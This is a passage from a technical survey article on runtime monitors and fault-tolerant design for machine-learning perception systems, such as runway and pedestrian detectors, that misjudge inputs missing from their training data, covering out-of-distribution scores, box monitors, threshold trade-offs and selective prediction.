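# Fault-tolerant design and real-time monitoring of AI systems: what they can and cannot catch when errors come from gaps in training data

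## Training-data gaps, monitors and fallbacks: the basic ideas

A training-data gap is a kind of case that an artificial intelligence (AI) system encounters in use but that is missing, rare or misrepresented in the data its model learned from. For example, a driving system trained only on data from dry, sunny streets has a gap for snowy ones. A wrong output in such a case is a misjudgement if the system's hardware and code are working as built.

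Fault-tolerant design is the older engineering discipline of building systems that keep working acceptably after something inside them goes wrong. Its main tool for AI systems is the monitor, a component that checks the model's inputs, internal activity or outputs while the system runs and can reject a result or raise an alarm. The fallback is what the system does after a rejection, which may be to stop, switch to a simpler method or ask a person.

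### Why a model answers on cases its data did not cover

Many of these systems contain a neural network, a long formula with a very large number of adjustable values. Training feeds the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, adjusts the values slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this many times. The resulting function fits the examples and usually similar cases too. Training puts little constraint on the function's output for other inputs, but it still produces one for every input. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a model that learned a sine wave from inputs between −π and π. Outside that range its predictions no longer follow the wave, but it still returns a number for each input. This model also outputs an error band that widens outside the range, but most models in practical use have no such band.

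The same thing happens with behaviour. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes racing drones that beat the Swiss champion by half a second but lost easily to human champions after small changes to the track.

A classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, adds a further difficulty. For each class k the network computes a raw score z_k, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

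p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

People read the largest softmax share as the model's confidence. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. Suppose the raw scores are 2 for cat and −1 for dog. Softmax then gives cat a share of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. This figure only compares cat with dog, because softmax has no share for "neither".

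Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, trained classifiers on some categories from three plankton image collections, then tested them on categories they had held back, including bubbles and fibres. The classifiers correctly labelled about 96 to 98% of images from the known categories, but they also gave between 28 and 50% of the unknown images a confidence above 0.90. They repeatedly mistook particular unknown categories for particular known ones, which in a survey could look like a bloom of a species that had not bloomed.

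Researchers have offered different explanations for this high confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, traced it to the function a ReLU network computes, which is made of linear pieces. ReLU networks are a very common type. Far enough out in any direction, the function stays on one linear piece, so the difference between two raw scores usually keeps growing with distance, and softmax pushes the larger share towards one. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that this extrapolation mattered less in their experiments than overlap. By the network's final layer, many unfamiliar images have much the same internal numbers as familiar ones, so the last step cannot separate them. They also found that softmax confidence does modestly well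 at flagging unfamiliar inputs, and engineers have built many detection scores on it. But overlap is the more awkward problem for a monitor, because one that reads the final layer cannot separate those images either.

### Six kinds of gap

- A new kind of object. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with a fixed list of categories, that meets a dog crossing the road. "Dog" is not on the list, so the model cannot be right.
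- Changed conditions. The object is familiar, but fog has altered its image.
- A rare case that looks ordinary. On a scan, an uncommon tumour can resemble a common and harmless cyst. The image is like thousands in the training set, but hardly any of those showed the tumour.
- An under-represented group. A skin-cancer classifier that learned mostly from photographs of light skin may do worse on dark skin. If the test photographs have the same imbalance, its average score will hide this.
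- A missing variable. A model recommends drug doses from records that omit kidney function. Two patients with identical records get the same dose, although one of them clears the drug half as fast.
- A misleading cue. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that stamps a mark on the image. A model can score well in training by relying on the mark, and then go wrong at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

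Real cases can belong to several of these categories at once, and the boundaries are debatable. Ferreira and colleagues treat fog separately from a pedestrian in a winter coat seen by a detector trained on summer data. Cleaning up the image or adding a backup sensor may help with fog, but not with the coat. For monitoring, the important difference is how much of the gap is visible in the input. Fog changes nearly every pixel, while the missing kidney measurement changes nothing in the record. Collecting more records with the same columns would not supply it.

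### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineers have a settled vocabulary for things going wrong. Much of safety analysis builds on the version in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error.

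If a memory cell in a brake controller is damaged, the damage is a fault, which lies dormant until the program reads the cell. The program then computes a wrong speed, which is an error. If the wrong speed reaches the brakes and the car stops late, the controller has failed, and that failure is a fault in the larger system, the car. Many errors never cause a failure. Usage varies, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard in which an error comes first and a fault is its manifestation in the software. The order used here is the one from 2004, in which the fault comes first.

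Fault tolerance breaks the chain before it reaches a failure, and textbook accounts divide the work into roughly four steps:

1. Detect the error, for instance by comparing the results of two computers.
2. Contain it, so that the bad value does not spread to other parts.
3. Recover, by going back to a saved state, moving to a new state from which the system can carry on, or using spare copies to cover for the damaged one.
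4. Repair the fault itself.

The lists differ in detail. Nelson's 1990 review of fault-tolerant hardware adds fault masking, and HPI's *Dependable Systems* course slides (2010) credit the textbook authors Lee and Anderson with a division that starts with detection and "damage confinement". Avižienis and colleagues count repair as maintenance because it needs someone or something outside the system. Recovery may be partial. A system that continues with reduced function instead of failing completely shows graceful degradation.

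Burton (2022) applies this chain to trained models in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. Limits in the training data or the network's design leave the model with an insufficiency, which stays hidden until a certain input, the triggering condition, exposes it. The model then gives a wrong output, and if later processing does not compensate, the system acts unsafely. This is similar to the damaged memory cell, but differs in two ways.

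When a gap in training data causes an error, nothing in the system has broken, and the network performs the same arithmetic as it does when its output is right. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, call this a silent failure: a confident wrong output with no crash, exception or error code. They drove a simulated car with a standard pedestrian detector through 100 scenarios full of rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The detector fell short of the safety requirement in 31 of them, and the system gave no internal sign of trouble in any of the 31. Car industry standards distinguish such failures from faults. As *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains, ISO 26262 covers hardware faults and systematic faults, ISO 21448 covers functions that are insufficient although nothing has malfunctioned, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI and works alongside both.

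The harder problem is the lack of a specification. A checker for a brake controller can compare the output with a written rule. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a factory robot must not hit anyone, so a laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and the monitor compares it with the braking distance. Nobody can write such a rule to define which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian, which is a large part of why engineers turned to machine learning. Burton describes training data as standing in for a detailed specification. Any gap in the data is therefore also a gap in the specification.

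Engineers can still write partial rules. Burton uses a contract of the form A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)), meaning that whenever input i meets assumptions A, the system's output M(i) must satisfy a guarantee G, such as a limit on how many frames in a row may miss a pedestrian. Yang and Wang tested a rule of this sort, which required anything the detector labelled a pedestrian within 30 metres to keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. A monitor enforcing it flagged 29 of the 31 silent failures. In the other two, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover. They propose adding a rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". A simulator can check that rule because it has the pedestrians' true positions, but a car on the road would need a second, more accurate source of that information.

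### Three sets of inputs

With no full specification, engineers describe where a model should work by other means, and three sets of inputs recur in the literature.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written statement of the conditions in which a system should work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an ODD for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The conditions are clear daylight, good weather, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone.

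In-distribution inputs come from the same statistical source as the training data. All other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). The boundary between the two is vague. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No step clearly marks the point where the photographs stop resembling the training data.

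The model scope is the set of inputs on which a given model is correct, so retraining the model changes it. Guérin and colleagues write it as D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. This definition is exact, but a running system cannot apply it because doing so requires the true answer.

The three overlap but are not the same. Inside the ODD, a model may generalise, meaning that it is right about an input unlike its training data, such as a runway in pale desert when the training airports were all green. It may also make an in-distribution error, where it is wrong about an input that closely resembles the training data. A model cannot generalise to a new kind of object, because the correct label is not available to it. Dario and colleagues place the in-distribution set wholly inside the ODD, reasoning that developers should collect data to match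 the written conditions. In practice, much of the data may not match. Only 7,868 of their 12,212 training images, about 64%, met the landing conditions, and they discarded the rest before training.

### Measuring a monitor

A monitor can fail by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of its performance. Dario and colleagues count three things over n test cases. Let y_i be the right answer for case x_i, and let m(x_i) be 1 if the monitor rejects the model's output and 0 if it accepts it.

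- Safety gain = (1/n) × the number of cases with f(x_i) ≠ y_i and m(x_i) = 1
- Residual hazard = (1/n) × the number of cases with f(x_i) ≠ y_i and m(x_i) = 0
- Availability cost = (1/n) × the number of cases with f(x_i) = y_i and m(x_i) = 1

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate. A monitor moves errors from residual hazard to safety gain, but it does not improve the model.

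Suppose a model receives ten cases, all within its operational design domain (ODD). Seven resemble the training data, and the model gets six of those right. The other three are unfamiliar, and it gets one right. It is wrong on three of the ten.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Rejects every unfamiliar input | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
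| Rejects every wrong output | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs lets through the one in-distribution error and rejects the one good generalisation. Rejecting every input removes the hazard but leaves no service. Real monitors do worse than the middle rows of the table. On the runway images, the model was wrong about 20% of the time under a strict test of how closely its box fit the runway. Dario and colleagues ran three monitors in series, one for each set of inputs, and measured a safety gain of 0.097, a residual hazard of 0.105 and an availability cost of 0.311. The monitors caught about half the errors but rejected roughly 41% of all images.

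These counts simplify an earlier and more general definition. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, give each situation a safety score S and a mission score M, and average over the ODD. With f for the model alone, f+m for the model with its monitor, and f* for a perfect model:

- Safety gain = average of S(f+m) − S(f)
- Residual hazard = average of S(f*) − S(f+m)
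- Availability cost = average of M(f) − M(f+m)

The general form can give errors different weights, since missing a pedestrian on the pavement is usually less dangerous than missing one in the road. It also allows the safety gain to be negative, because a rejection can itself cause harm, as when a car brakes hard on a clear motorway. The simple count leaves out harm from rejections, so using it means assuming that the fallback is safe.

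Both versions require a labelled test set, which Guerin and colleagues explicitly assume represents the whole ODD. If the test set lacks the same cases as the training data, the calculation misses errors on those cases and underestimates the residual hazard.

Engineers disagree about where to put their effort. Some want to detect unfamiliar inputs and refuse to act on them. Others want to predict the model's errors, however familiar the input. A more sceptical group would add guards, which are simple, separately built components that can override the model's output, so that safety does not depend on knowing when the model is wrong. Still others would reduce the gaps themselves through better coverage, tighter limits on use and updates from the field. These groups disagree about whether a gap leaves anything for a monitor to detect, and whether backups fail together with the model for the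 same reason (a common-mode failure). They also disagree about whether a safe fallback exists once the system has rejected an output, and whether developers repair gaps faster than new ones open through drift, the gradual change in what a service encounters.

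## The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers cannot list every case missing from their training data, but proponents of detecting unfamiliar inputs argue that they do not need to. Developers can use the data they have to describe what is familiar, then make the system give no answer for inputs too far from it. A monitor built this way needs neither examples of the missing cases nor the correct answer for each input.

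In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Hodge, Paterson and Habli, safety researchers at the University of York, argue for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They say that once a system leaves a controlled setting, developers can no longer assume, as they often do, that its inputs will come from the same source as its training data. The work then shifts, they argue, from tuning for known conditions to detecting new ones. Their example is a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside its operational design domain (ODD), while a rare European sign lies inside the ODD but appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. They want the system to recognise both situations.

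Another argument for detecting unfamiliar inputs is that a test score only measures how a model does on inputs like the test images. The model may also be right about a very different input, but the score gives no grounds for expecting it. Similarly, a bridge rated for 20 tonnes might well carry a 25-tonne lorry, but the driver should still turn back. By this argument, rejecting a right answer on a strange input is a reasonable precaution, though it still reduces availability.

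Machine-learning researchers developed most of the detection methods. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published the standard baseline in 2017, and Yixuan Li co-wrote the papers that introduced two of the later scores described below.

### What the European aviation regulator asks for

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has written this kind of monitoring into its guidance. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It asks an applicant to design the system so that it can:

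- indicate how confident it is in each output
- check that its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution
- check that its outputs stay within the specified performance limits
- check that its confidence stays at the specified level
- record the results of these checks

A range check tests whether an aircraft's altitude is between two limits. A distribution check compares the altitudes that occur in service with those the developers planned for, so it can find a problem even when every value is within the limits. EASA also wants operators' day-to-day data to show whether the inputs are drifting from the original assumptions.

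Issue 02 describes itself as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, and the rules are still changing. EASA (2026) reports that it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, and published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026. It says Issue 03 extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

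The guidance specifies what a system must be able to do but leaves much of the method to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that, as a result, developers get little help in turning assumptions about the whole system into an ODD for the trained component. This affects monitoring because a monitor can only enforce limits that have been written down.

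### Rules on operating conditions

The simplest monitor checks those written limits directly. Let v_1, v_2 and so on be measured conditions, each with a permitted range from l_i to u_i. The monitor rejects the input if any condition is out of range:

m(x) = 1 if v_i < l_i or v_i > u_i for any i, and 0 otherwise

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built a runtime monitor for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A neural network checks images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad, and the drone must abort the landing if the network detects any. The drone may fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, but the network has tighter limits: an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of at most 10 metres per second, a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical, and a position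 inside a mapped area of the airfield.

Each limit is based on how it affects the image. People take up only a few pixels when the drone flies high, blur when it flies fast, and appear from a different angle when the camera tilts. The limit on the mapped area keeps the background plain. Torens and colleagues set the values using the available training data and engineering judgement.

Engineers can read such rules and test them exhaustively, and the sensors behind them do not depend on the network. But the rules only cover conditions that someone thought to measure. For example, a person in an unusual costume breaks none of them if the airfield and altitude are right.

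### Scores from the model's output

To detect things that nobody specified in advance, a monitor needs a general measure of familiarity. Each method below computes a score U(x) that should be higher for less familiar inputs. The monitor rejects an input when U(x) exceeds a threshold τ.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline is maximum softmax probability. It takes the softmax shares p_k that the classifier already produces and uses the largest:

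U(x) = 1 − max_k p_k

This takes almost no computation, but it is subject to softmax's overconfidence. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks to read handwritten digits and showed them 10,000 pictures of clothes. About 4,000 of the pictures received a digit label with a softmax share between 0.95 and 1.

A common fix is to divide every raw score z_k by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 3, the 95% share for cat in the earlier frog example drops to 73%. The labels stay in the same order, but high shares spread out and become easier to separate. When Cheng and colleagues used T = 3 and rejected any image whose largest share was under 0.6, they filtered out a large part of the clothing images and kept the performance on digits. ODIN, the method they were illustrating, also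 changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the largest share, on the theory that this share rises more for familiar inputs.

The energy score uses the raw scores before softmax discards their overall size:

U(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose an ordinary cat photograph gives raw scores of 12 for cat and 9 for dog, while the frog gives 2 and −1 as before. Softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is 3 for both images, so it gives each a 95% probability of being a cat. The energy scores are far apart, at about −12.05 for the cat and −2.05 for the frog. The method works to the extent that unfamiliar inputs produce small raw scores, but the example of the clothes and digits shows that a network can also produce large ones for inputs far from its training data.

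### Distances and boxes inside the network

Other monitors use the activations from one step earlier, which are the numbers an internal layer computes for an input x. These form a list h(x) with one entry per neuron. For a single neuron whose activation h has mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training data, the obvious check is the Z-score, (h − μ)/σ. If the neuron's activations follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of training inputs have Z-scores between −3 and 3.

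Checking neurons one at a time can miss a strange combination. Suppose two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, and both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input with activations of 2 and −2 passes both Z-score checks, although the training data contain almost nothing like it. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by using the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the neurons vary together. For a classifier, engineers compute a mean μ_k for each class and take the distance to the closest one:

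U(x) = min_k √[(h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)]

In the example, the point (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1 and the point (2, −2) a distance of about 8.9.

The formula suits data in which each class forms a single rounded cluster. Cheng and colleagues warn against assuming without checking that data follow a bell curve, and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. This inequality is much weaker, guaranteeing only that at least 89% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, compared with 99.7% for a bell curve.

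Nearest-neighbour distance avoids assuming a shape. The monitor stores the activations of the training inputs, and for each new input it finds the k-th closest:

U(x) = ‖h(x) − h_(k)‖

Here h_(k) is the k-th nearest stored list, and engineers usually scale all lists to length one first. Using, say, the tenth neighbour instead of the first prevents one odd training example from making everything near it look familiar. The method needs memory for the stored lists and a search at every prediction.

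A box monitor comes from researchers in formal methods, who prove properties of programs. For each neuron i, it records the lowest and highest activation over the training data, plus a small margin δ:

m_i = min h_i − δ, M_i = max h_i + δ

A box monitor records the interval that each monitored neuron's activations span on the training data, and rejects an input if any activation falls outside its interval. The check is fast and accepts every training input. A single box may enclose a lot of empty space, because the training data rarely fill its corners. One remedy is to group the data into clusters and give each its own box. Some monitors also allow a few violations before raising an alarm. A related monitor records only which neurons are on and which are off, and rejects patterns that differ in too many places from every pattern in the training data.

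All these methods rely on the network to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, so the overlap Pearce and colleagues found in the final layer limits them all. Dario and colleagues would reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that look only at the input. When a monitor reads the network's activations, an alarm may mean that the input is strange or that the network misinterpreted an ordinary one, so they class box monitors and softmax scores with the methods for finding the model's errors. Most of the literature uses the term more broadly, to include these methods.

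### Setting the threshold

To reject inputs using any of these scores, the monitor needs a threshold, τ. Engineers usually run the monitor on familiar inputs that they kept out of training and set τ so that 95% of them pass. This requires no unfamiliar examples, so engineers can set τ without knowing which unfamiliar inputs the system will encounter.

How many unfamiliar inputs a detector catches depends on how far their scores are from those of familiar inputs. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for familiar inputs, 1 for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble them, and 2 for obviously unfamiliar inputs.

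| Familiar inputs rejected | Foreign inputs caught | Near misses caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 9% |
| 5% | 64% | 26% |
| 16% | 84% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold moves the system down the table. More unfamiliar inputs are caught, and more familiar ones are lost with them.

Papers often summarise the trade-off in one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the AUROC for the foreign inputs is a high 0.92, but more than a third of them still pass at the conventional threshold.

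False alarms also add up quickly. If a camera runs at ten frames a second and its monitor rejects 5% of familiar frames, the monitor raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. If one frame in a thousand is unfamiliar and the monitor catches 90% of those, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how well thresholds work when the threat is new. They built 24 monitors by combining three image collections, two network designs and four methods: softmax, energy, Mahalanobis distance and boxes. They tested each monitor against nine threats, including new kinds of object, blur, and images that an attacker had altered to fool the network. They counted a rejection as right only if the model's answer was wrong, which is a stricter standard than whether the input was unfamiliar.

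Thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on examples of the threat the monitor would later face. This is a problem for a method meant to handle unforeseen threats. As Dang and colleagues point out, engineers who had such examples would normally add them to the training data.

Tuning on a mixture of eight other threats did not solve the problem. By one balanced measure, it did worse than tuning on familiar data alone, probably because the mixture ranged from changes that hardly affected the model to invisible ones that caused errors. The choice of measure also mattered. In early runs, the researchers used F1, a common score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that were justified. In 116 of 864 runs, the resulting threshold rejected every test input. The researchers then compared two remedies: balancing the data and switching to a measure that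 gives no credit to a monitor that rejects everything.

### Obvious strangers and near misses

Researchers distinguish far-OOD inputs, which have little in common with the training data, from near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble it. A photograph of a house number is far-OOD for a model trained on images of animals, while an unfamiliar dog breed is near-OOD for a model trained on other breeds. Near-OOD inputs are generally harder to detect, and they may matter more for safety. A landing system will seldom receive images unrelated to landing, but it will often receive images of runways in lighting or landscapes that its training data barely covered.

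*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys published monitors and reaches a similar conclusion: no single monitor covers all the risks. Methods that analyse inputs work for obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler problems such as rare environmental conditions. Methods that read internal activations reveal more but often need a lot of computing power, and methods that read outputs suffer from the network's overconfidence.

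A score can miss differences that are obvious to a person, though. In the clothing test, 40% of the pictures passed as near-certain handwritten digits. The plankton images that Chen and colleagues held back were much closer to the training data, yet a broadly similar share passed with high confidence. The two results come from different networks and cut-offs, so they cannot be used to rank the tasks, but they show that a detector's result on one set of unfamiliar images is a poor guide to its result on another. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own demonstration, which used clothes as the only unfamiliar images, and call for more principled data collection.

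### The runway experiment

The aircraft-landing experiment by Dario and colleagues provides more complete evidence because it measures how much several monitors on one model improve safety and how much they reduce availability. The researchers trained the model on images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others.

The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the landing cone, for example a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how disordered the pixels are) and amount of edges. It fits a curve to each property over the training images and rejects an image if any one value is extreme. The box monitor reads the network's last layer before the output, and the researchers built its boxes only from correct detections.

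The three monitors together caught about half of the model's errors (9.7 of 20.2 percentage points). They also wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images, which is 39% of those the model got right.

An operator would also want to know the error rate among the images the monitors accept. Dario and colleagues do not report it, but it can be calculated from their counts. The monitors accepted 59.2% of the images, and the errors they missed were 10.5% of all images, so about 17.7% of accepted images were errors. The monitors therefore reduced the error rate only from 20.2% to 17.7%, while rejecting four images in ten.

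The same arithmetic works for each monitor. It is useful to compare each one with a monitor that rejects the same number of images at random. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published results.

| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors caught (share of all images) | Errors caught by random rejection | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
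| ODD | 20.5% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 19.9% |
| Box | 10.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| ODD and box | 27.7% | 7.4% | 5.6% | 17.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 17.7% |

On these ordinary images, the OOD monitor did little better than chance, beating random rejection by about five images out of 2,212. Adding it to the other two monitors removed another 13.1% of the images, but these had about the same error rate as the images that remained. The box monitor did best relative to the number of images it rejected, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would.

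Dario and colleagues then damaged the test images in five ways, at three strengths each. The next table shows the share of images that the OOD monitor rejected, which is the sum of its safety gain and availability cost, with the model's error rate in brackets. On undamaged images, the monitor rejected 19% and the model's error rate was 20%.

| Damage | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% (32%) | 100% (60%) | 100% (82%) |
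| Brightness | 81% (28%) | 98% (45%) | 100% (61%) |
| Defocus blur | 34% (25%) | 100% (42%) | 100% (62%) |
| Fog | 40% (24%) | 79% (26%) | 95% (29%) |
| Frosted blur | 20% (27%) | 19% (39%) | 72% (41%) |

Under strong noise, the monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, which is sensible when the model is wrong four times out of five. This is harder to defend under mild noise, where the monitor still rejected almost every image although the model was right on about 68% of them. The result under strong fog was similar.

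The monitor failed in the opposite way on medium frosted blur, which distorts an image as frosted glass does. The model's error rate nearly doubled, but the monitor rejected no more images than it had when they were undamaged. It caught errors on 6.0% of the images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on about 7.5%. This is probably because the blur changes the four measured properties very little.

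Comparing the monitor with random rejection within one type of damage can understate its value, because its job is to separate damaged images from ordinary ones, and in service the two arrive mixed. If one image in ten has strong noise and the rest are ordinary, the model's overall error rate is 26.3%. The OOD monitor removes all the noisy images, which lowers the rate among accepted images to 19.9%. Random rejection could not achieve this. If the damage is medium frosted blur instead, the rate is about 22% with or without the monitor. So the monitor can be worth having for the kinds of change it measures.

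The box monitor had the reverse pattern. It was the most selective on ordinary images, but under strong noise it caught errors on only 4.7% of images and missed them on 76.9%. Dario and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on the model, since whatever disturbs the model also disturbs the monitor, and they therefore argue for running an input check first. There may also be a simpler cause: the monitor examines the runways that the model has detected, so it has nothing to examine when noise makes the model detect none.

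Two choices make the results look worse than they might. First, Dario and colleagues used a very simple OOD monitor to illustrate the principle, and they note that more complex ones consider several properties together. A monitor that used the network's activations might well have detected the frosted blur. Second, they defined errors strictly. The overlap between the predicted and true boxes had to be at least 70% of their combined area, while most applications require 50%, and one missed or extra box made the whole image count as wrong.

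A better detector would help with the first problem more than the second. Many of the strict errors are probably boxes placed slightly off an ordinary runway in clear weather, and nothing in such an image would trigger an input check. Researchers who train monitors on the model's own mistakes start from such cases. Guérin and colleagues' simulation of a perfect detector, and theorems on when detection can be learned, raise doubts that are not limited to any particular design. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system.

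## The case for predicting the model's own errors

Input checks miss errors on ordinary images, so some researchers argue that a monitor should predict whether the model is wrong on a given input, however familiar the input looks. Guérin and colleagues made this case in 2022. They call the task out-of-model-scope detection, because the ideal monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside the model's scope, meaning those the model gets wrong.

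The change is mainly in how engineers judge a monitor, because softmax scores, energy scores, distances and boxes can all serve either purpose. Under the new standard, which Dang and colleagues also applied, a rejection is correct only if the model's answer was wrong.

### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Part of the argument is that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. With data as complex as images, even ordinary test photographs almost always fall outside the region that the training photographs enclose, so the only inputs that certainly belong are the training examples. Anyone who assembles a test set of unfamiliar images therefore has to decide what counts as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes need a stand-in for a goal they cannot measure, but the model's errors are easy to measure because checking for one takes only a labelled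 image and the model's answer.

To test the stand-in, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They paired three image collections with nine unfamiliar sets each, covering new kinds of object, changed conditions and deliberate attacks, and used two network designs. Because they knew which set each image came from, they could reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. Even with new kinds of object, which should suit such a detector best because the model gets all of them wrong, it let through more than 7% of the model's errors in most of the tests. It let through more when conditions changed or an attacker had altered the images, and it also rejected many right answers.

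The share of errors that a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs misses depends on how common those inputs are. These test sets contained many, but they may be rare in service. Suppose 1% of inputs show a new kind of object, and a classifier is wrong on all of those and on 5% of familiar inputs. Among 1,000 inputs, it makes 10 errors on new objects and about 50 on familiar inputs, so the detector catches 10 of about 60 errors.

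Real monitors also ranked differently under the two standards. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The new standard also affects how engineers build a monitor. One network misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. Such images tend to be outliers, which stretch a box monitor's boxes. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with hardly any loss of precision. Dario and colleagues also left out misclassified training images when they built their box monitor, the most selective of their three on ordinary runway images.

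### Selective prediction

A selective prediction model answers some inputs and abstains on the rest. It has a predictor f, a confidence score g and a threshold τ. It returns f(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise.

Raising the threshold τ reduces the share of cases the system answers. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines the resulting curve, which plots average error on the answered cases against the share answered. For example, a model might get seven of ten cases right, with its three errors ranking fifth, eighth and tenth in confidence.

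| Share of cases answered | Error rate among answers | Error rate with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

The confident error in fifth place does the most harm. The system can avoid it only by abstaining on six cases, three of which it would have got right.

Selective prediction can work well on familiar data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Geifman and El-Yaniv on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their model answered only for the 60% of images with the highest softmax confidence, which cut the error rate to 2%. An answer counted as an error only if the right label was not among the model's five best guesses.

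Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied why real systems fall short of perfect ordering. If a model is right on a share a of all cases and the system answers a share c, the best possible accuracy among its answers is:

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

Of the undamaged runway images, the detector got 79.8% right and the box monitor accepted 89.4%. If the monitor had rejected only images the detector got wrong, the error rate among accepted images would have been 10.7%, but it was 18.1%.

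Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to five sources. Some cases are ambiguous even to the best possible model, such as two patients whose identical records omit the kidney measurement. The actual model may be too limited to learn the pattern, or its confidence score may rank the cases badly. The test set may be too small to set the threshold accurately. The fifth source covers imperfect training and differences between the test data and the data the model receives in use.

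### Calibration and ensembles

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right in about 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. Calibration makes a confidence threshold meaningful. If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as asking a person, a calibrated system should ask whenever its confidence is below 95%.

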